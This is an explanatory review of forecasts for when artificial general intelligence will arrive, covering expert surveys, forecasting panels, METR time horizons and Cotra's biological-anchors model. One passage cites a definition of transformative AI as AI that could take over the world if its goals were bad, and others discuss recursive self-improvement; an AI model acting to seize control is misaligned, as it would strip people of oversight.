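# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the technical paradigms they assume

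## What a forecast of AGI states and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Whether it already exists depends on how strictly one defines it. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems at the time qualified. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, used a slightly stricter definition in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, but agreed that the matter was open to debate. Most forecasters still place AGI in the future, at dates from next year to the next century.

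An AGI forecaster names an event, sometimes loosely, and gives the chance that it will have happened by a certain year. The forecaster also assumes some way of building AGI, whether by enlarging today's language models, handing AI research over to AI, copying the way the brain learns, or using an idea nobody has had yet. Forecasters often leave this assumption unstated, but it can put their dates years apart even when they agree on every fact about recent progress.

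### The events behind one word

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, and concede that it leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Surveys of researchers usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, but define it in two quite different ways. In one survey it meant machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the largest recent one it meant the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That survey had a separate question about the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. The median answers were 2047 for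 HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

Other definitions differ on whether AGI must include robotics. Several forecasters have estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which doesn't require robotics. The forecasting site Metaculus includes it in its criteria. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the Metaculus criteria are too strict because they include robotics, and too lax because a system could meet all of them and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research.

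A further group of events concerns AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses three of them:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, as the group explains in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
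- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last of these comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Summarizing that post as "AGI in 2027" merges two events with different odds.

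Full automation of AI research may or may not lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI) speeds up until it yields systems far beyond any human. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to new evidence that AI was already accelerating work at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Davidson moved strongly towards an early date for automated research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow recursive self-improvement.

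Finally, some forecasts are about society and predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Ord gives two signs of it: the AI could take over the world if its goals were bad, and it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Capability alone doesn't bring about such a change. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when ordinary products and workplaces use it, and when it measurably affects economies or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the same lag may not recur. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

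### A timeline is a distribution

Forecasters use the word "timeline" for a probability distribution over the date of a named event. The curve is nearly always lopsided because the event cannot happen before today but could be decades away. It climbs quickly to a peak in the near years and then falls slowly. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%.

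When a forecast has a long right-hand tail, its mode and median differ. Ord's example is the early 2026 forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Its mode was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Kokotajlo moved the forecast earlier in the November revision, but a single year still doesn't convey such a wide range, because most people who hear "four years" take it to mean something like three to five.

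*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Many readers mistook the title for the authors' best estimate. Seven months later, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A distribution may also be conditional. The AI Futures forecasters admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had been leaving that possibility out. Since August 2026 they have given figures for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would expect AGI later than those figures suggest, even if they agree with every technical judgement behind them.

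The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years, while those with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. By 2025, many people who still argued for long timelines expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years, a forecast that had counted as short a few years earlier. A median more than ten years away now counts as long. This change may be mostly limited to the technology world. A commenter replying to Toner on the Effective Altruism Forum described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the question of whether AI might soon do their jobs.

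### Paradigms, and how people measure the present one

A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, including what developers train, what signal they train it on, and how it learns. The current one starts with a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the main kind, first learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. For years, the most reliable way to improve them was scaling, which means increasing computing power, data and model size without changing the basic method.

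Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, for example by running a program's tests or checking a mathematical answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as a contrasting example of a task where success is hard to define or slow to appear. Much of the argument about whether the present paradigm will reach AGI is about how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

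The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

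A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers without background knowledge of the project, rather than people who have worked on it for years. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

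The horizon has nevertheless grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 110 minutes for the best models and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's tasks later became too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November 2026 with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish work that would take a person about a week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did far worse. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

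Extending this line to a date for AGI requires two more assumptions, both doubtful. The first is that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The second assumption is that a particular horizon corresponds to AGI. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures forecasters doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder, and they now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

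Several researchers expect AGI to come from other approaches. Steven Byrnes looks to the learning algorithms of the human brain, which engineers might reproduce. Unlike whole brain emulation, this would not require copying a particular person's brain. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves and then use those predictions to plan. Richard Sutton favours agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions. Today's models, which do most of their learning in separate training runs, largely lack this ability, called continual learning. François Chollet would have machines search for small programs that solve an unfamiliar problem from a few examples, and Gary Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A mixed position holds that language models need only become good enough at AI research to discover whatever they lack.

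### How doubt about the paradigm moves the date

A forecaster who isn't sure which of these views is right has to average over them. Let *p* be the probability that the present approach is enough to produce the named event. Then:

P(AGI by year *t*) = *p* × P(AGI by *t*, if the present approach suffices) + (1 − *p*) × P(AGI by *t*, if it does not)

This is ordinary probability theory, and everyone who gives a date for AGI assumes some version of it. The figures below are invented to illustrate it.

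| | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the present approach suffices | 60% | 90% |
| Chance if it does not | 10% | 35% |
| Overall chance with *p* = 0.6 | 40% | 68% |
| Overall chance with *p* = 0.3 | 25% | 51.5% |

For 2030 and *p* = 0.6, the sum is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. Lowering *p* to 0.3 reduces the total to 25%. With linear interpolation between the two years, the median moves from about 2032 to late 2035. The last two rows assume the same speed of progress and differ only in how confident the forecaster is that the assumed paradigm leads to AGI.

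How much a change in *p* affects the forecast depends on the gap between the two conditional chances. The overall figure for 2030 fell by 15 points because *p* fell by 0.3 and the gap was 50 points. Someone who thinks a replacement paradigm would follow quickly, perhaps because AI would do most of the searching, has a small gap, so their forecast changes little with *p*. The same change in *p* has a larger effect on the forecast of someone who expects a replacement to take thirty years.

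The formula also accounts for much of the long right-hand tail. With *p* = 0.6, there is a 32% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2036, and 26 of those 32 points come from the branch in which the present approach fails. If 2036 passed without AGI, this forecaster should lower the probability that the present approach suffices from 60% to about 19% (6 points out of 32), even without any new published argument against it.

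Forecasting a date by extrapolating a trend line amounts to setting *p* at 1. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists fourteen common mistakes, the first of which is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing, or making incremental improvements to what the field already has. If AGI needs a new architecture, the current rate of progress is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

*p* is still hard to estimate, because it depends on the event being forecast and on what counts as "the present approach". Language models might be enough for an Automated Coder but not for TED-AI. Some researchers see heavy reinforcement learning as a refinement of language models, while others see it as a new paradigm. A forecaster who defines the present approach narrowly will report a lower *p*, but should also raise the chance of early arrival in the case where a new approach is needed, since some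 of the successors would then be close to ready. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about *p* only because they define the present approach differently, and still give the same date.

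## Surveys and forecasting panels that name no paradigm

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys. The organisers ask hundreds or thousands of people when some event will happen, then combine the answers into a single curve. Respondents don't have to explain how anyone will build the system, so two of them can give the same year even if one expects larger language models to be enough and the other expects a new idea in the 2030s.

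### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two rounds were sent to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. AI Impacts received 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies.

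The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to disregard whether anyone would adopt it, to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which came after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

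In 2023, 774 people answered a question about the full automation of labour, compared with 1,714 for HLMI. Labour would be fully automated when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent in 2016 expected a 50% chance of this within 100 years. The combined forecast was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

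In 2023 respondents put the two events 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded sixty years in the other two surveys as well. Yet the events sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI to outdo people at everything, including AI research, and the world then to go two generations without automating all jobs.

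Grace and colleagues don't know the reason either, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the labour question, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have assumed that "occupation" included physical work and "task" did not, or may have forecast when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instructions.

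Anyone who quotes only the HLMI date is choosing the earlier of two answers to almost the same question. When AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it called its own headline figure biased because the figure left out the answers about labour.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". It has since given them the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle points to an earlier arrival but gives no year, and it reflects what researchers believed in 2024, before the progress of the next two years.

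### How wording and arithmetic move the date

The 2023 survey also tested how the wording of its questions affected the answers. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the others fixed numbers of years, such as ten or twenty, and asked how likely HLMI was within that time. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057, although in principle both formats measure points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the combined estimate of 2047.

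The analysts took two more steps to turn the answers into a curve. Each respondent gave only three points, so they first fitted a full probability distribution to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at the present and trail off to the right. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly. Its cumulative probability also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

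The analysts then average the fitted curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that respondent *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the combined forecast is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

In a hypothetical survey, three people give HLMI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 40%, though two of the three think it quite unlikely, and the median is 20%. Both are valid summaries, but a confident minority can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

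In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers using flexible curves that match all three of a respondent's points, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and pooled the HLMI and labour questions into one forecast. Changing the curves made little difference. Pooling mattered much more, because it included the late dates from the labour question, which most reports of the survey had left out. The pooled forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas Grace and colleagues had found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 in the same responses. A journalist could therefore defensibly report either a 50% or a 20% chance by the late 2040s, as long as the report said which event the number referred to.

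Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. In the 2023 sample, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The difference is much larger between that sample and the forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, who were given the same definition of HLMI. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They presumably took part because they already took the subject seriously, whereas Grace and colleagues contacted researchers based on where they had published.

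The 2023 survey also suggests that people don't answer these questions from a single, consistent view of the future. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That was three years later than the even-odds date for HLMI, when machines would supposedly do every task better than people. Different subsets of respondents answered the two questions, which explains how the inconsistency could arise but doesn't remove it. Individual forecasts for HLMI ranged very widely, yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its date, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

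### LEAP: a panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in who replied. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report.

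The panel's AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. And running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs. The human standard stays fixed at 2025 performance, so people who get better at their jobs with the help of AI don't raise the bar. (A footnote in the same post words AGI differently, in terms of the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

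The institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which they would reach that agreement if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming agreement is reached, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

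"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a tempting summary of these answers, but it leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the last column reaches 50%. Straight-line interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts it at about 2057, seven years after the headline date. This is probably slightly too late, because most timelines flatten over time, so more of the 20-point rise would fall in the earlier part of the interval.

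Multiplying one panel median by another also gives only an approximate result. For example, three invented panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 85.5%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those who are surest AGI will come also expect it soonest. Real panelists would probably rank roughly this way, so 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

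Settling the question by a panel vote gives it a definite answer without requiring the institute to test a system in every occupation, but it means that forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion. AGI could exist for some years before most panelists agreed that it did, particularly if the definition rules out a system that falls short in a single occupation. The panel could also declare AGI too early. Forecasters have to allow for both errors, and for not knowing who will be on the panel in the 2060s.

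Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. LEAP's experts reach even odds on their kind of AGI about ten years later, despite having seen nearly three more years of rapid progress. This is odd because HLMI is the harder event in most respects. It includes physical work, covers every task rather than 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people rather than allowing them to cost up to five times as much. Someone with consistent views should therefore expect LEAP's kind of AGI first. Part of the gap may come from the vote, the requirement for a commercial product, or the HLMI question's instruction to assume undisturbed science. Part of it surely arises because different people answered.

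LEAP's experts also seem to expect enormous effects without AGI. In the same wave, the institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies' impact on society. Experts gave a mean probability of 35% to the top two levels, which would make AI comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. Their overall chance of AGI by 2039, calculated from medians, is only about 20%. A few very high answers could have raised the mean and account for some of the difference, but some panelists probably think that AI could transform society while still failing to meet the definition of AGI in a few occupations.

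The panel's experts disagree widely, which its averages don't show. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters more so.

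An earlier LEAP question asked for a forecast of votes, which readers can easily mistake for a probability. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, with AI in the rapid one writing prize-worthy novels, outcompeting any human software engineer and independently developing cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the average expert's chance of the rapid scenario at 23%, against 28% for slow progress. A commenter objected that the summary didn't match the report.

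The panelists predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A respondent who answered 23% for "rapid" expected about a quarter of the panel to choose it. That respondent could be certain of the split and still think "rapid" had almost no chance of winning the vote, let alone of describing the world accurately. The AGI question in wave 8 is safer to interpret because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

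### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus lets anyone submit a date and revise it at any time, so its figures respond to news much faster than a survey. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions across many subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems. In 2020 the site's median forecast for this event was several decades away, but by early 2025 it was around 2031.

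The Metaculus date is far earlier than either LEAP's median or the HLMI date, but the four tests leave out most remote work, as 80,000 Hours objected. However, because the model car test requires a robot with good hands, a forecaster who expects language models to do most remote jobs by 2030 might still choose a later date. Metaculus participants are also self-selected and likely to follow AI closely.

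### What paradigm respondents had in mind

None of these questions specifies a method. "Unaided machines" could be descendants of today's chatbots, copies of human brains or something not yet invented. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods instead. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

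The finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI is some of the best available evidence that researchers' dates don't rest on scaling alone. But it doesn't give the probability *p* that the present approach suffices. The average could be 10% or 35%, depending on what respondents meant by "unlikely" and how confident the rest were. The phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also loose. A researcher who took it to mean ever larger models trained on ever more text could reject it and still expect AGI from language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning added. The question also gave no date, so doubters may have expected a replacement within five years or within fifty.

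Nor can anyone recover *p* from the dates. Take LEAP's rough 40% chance by 2050, and suppose that AGI would have a 90% chance of arriving by then if the present approach suffices. Rearranging the formula for averaging over paradigms gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 if the present approach fails:

| Assumed *p* | Implied chance by 2050 if a new approach is needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34% |
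| 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.40 | 7% |

All three rows fit the same published forecast. In the first, the forecaster doubts that the present approach will produce AGI but thinks a successor could well do so by 2050. In the last, nearly all the probability of AGI by 2050 comes from today's methods. If language models turned out to have reached their limit, the first forecaster would barely change the date, while the last would move it back by decades.

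Some of the AI Impacts questions give indirect clues about the paradigms respondents assume. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But they rated the effect of all five as substantial, which doesn't fit a belief that cheaper computing alone drives progress. The evidence is weak, because suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100% and may have misunderstood the question. The question also concerns the past, and a researcher can credit computing power with the last decade's progress and still think that the next step requires a new idea.

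Other answers bear on recursive self-improvement. In 2016, half the respondents to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI. In 2023, when respondents named jobs likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Someone who expected automated AI research to lead to the automation of other work would be unlikely to put it among the last. These respondents seem to have assumed that progress would continue at a roughly human pace until late in the process, and that assumption alone could move a forecast decades later.

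*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers described, in their own words, how they expected the automation of their work to proceed. Their accounts converged on a sequence in which AI tools first make programmers several times faster, then take on parts of research projects while people set the direction, and eventually run whole cycles of research alone. All but two were comfortable at least speculating about an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence, though they differed greatly on when it would come and how fast it would go.

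Interviews can reveal the mechanism behind a forecast, which a question asking only for a year would miss. But these interviewers asked specifically about the automation of AI research, so the answers can't show how many researchers would have based an AGI forecast on it unprompted.

A survey could measure assumptions about the paradigm more directly by asking each respondent for three probabilities: that a stated approach is sufficient for AGI, that AGI arrives by a given year if it is, and that AGI arrives by the same year if it isn't. The organisers could then check whether these were consistent with the respondent's overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute took a step in this direction in wave 8 of LEAP by asking what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but it left the answers out of its published highlights. The three-probability method would still need a definition of "the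 present approach" that all respondents read the same way, and the approach itself changes between waves.

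## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors: a date from the computing power of the brain

Ajeya Cotra's forecast assumes a particular way of building the AI, which the surveys do not. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, when it asked for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. *Draft report on AI timelines*, released in September 2020, ran to over 200 pages with its appendices and became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

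Cotra estimated when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Her median estimate was about 2050. The computation needed falls each year as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can buy rises, and the forecast is the date when the two meet.

### What training would cost

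Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra used the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence, as a guide. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that a model would need roughly ten times as many to do the same work.

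Those figures are for running a brain, but the forecast requires an estimate of the computation needed to train one. That estimate depends on what counts as the brain's training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) sets out the six answers Cotra considered, called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts everything a brain computes from birth to age 32, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP over roughly a billion seconds. Human designs are usually much less efficient than nature's, so Cotra raised the figure to around 10²⁷. She thought even that was too low, because it implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, had already used enough computation for transformative AI. She set the final median at 10²⁸.

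The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. It treats natural selection as a single search for a human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors ask what it would cost to train a network as powerful as a brain with the methods of 2020:

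Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × subjective seconds per data point

A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The last term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, while a model that plans research projects might need months of simulated work. Cotra regarded this as the report's largest uncertainty, so she used three ranges. The short range runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from there to about 32 years.

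The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. The report's median for the number of data points was 22 trillion. Multiplying these by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second gives 7 × 10³³, within a factor of five of Cotra's median for that anchor. (The report combines whole distributions, so multiplying central values gives only a rough match.)

Finally, the genome anchor keeps the brain's processing power but gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each data point then takes years, because evolution selected genomes only by how their owners' lives turned out.

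| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above far too low | – | 10% |

The estimates of training compute span 13 orders of magnitude, but half the weight lies at or below the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is close to that anchor.

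### When someone could pay for it

Cotra then projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

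Together these gave about an 8% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra also ran the model with more cautious and more aggressive inputs, which gave medians of 2090 and 2040 respectively, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

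The calculation assumes that deep learning as practised in 2020 would produce a transformative model given enough computation and data. Cotra gave this about an 80% chance. In the formula for averaging over paradigms, *p* is therefore 0.8, and the chance of success by any other route is set to zero because the model covers only this one. This helps explain why the distribution reaches only 78% by 2100. Cotra thought the probabilities for later years were too low, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. The probabilities for the earliest years were probably too high, since data, testing or regulation could delay a project with enough computing power.

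### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that a less capable model now seemed sufficient. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 it seemed enough to automate most machine learning research, because the automated researchers would soon build whatever else was missing. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the work ten times faster, it would take only one year. Programming also suits short horizons, because feedback comes quickly and there is plenty of code to learn from. Cotra therefore gave more weight to the anchors that required less computing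 power and added one for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

The report also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. That error equals about eight years of price declines at the rate the report assumed.

One change, however, pushed the forecast later. The new Chinchilla scaling experiments showed that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing power by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had based the size of her model on the brain, so using more data per parameter raised her estimate of the computing power needed. Several commenters objected that a more efficient way of training AI should not delay its arrival. They seem right, because developers don't have to build models the size of a brain.

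Cotra now works at METR, the evaluator that produces the time-horizon series. Cotra's most recent statement of views, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), is about software engineering rather than transformative AI. It revisits forecasts for 2026 that Cotra made on 14 January and considered "much too conservative" by early March.

### The input that moved the date

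The 2022 revision made many changes, but it didn't simply raise the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which has since turned out to be the report's worst input. Cotra had warned readers about that input because she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

The main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. Cotra reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to a benchmark but not to a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

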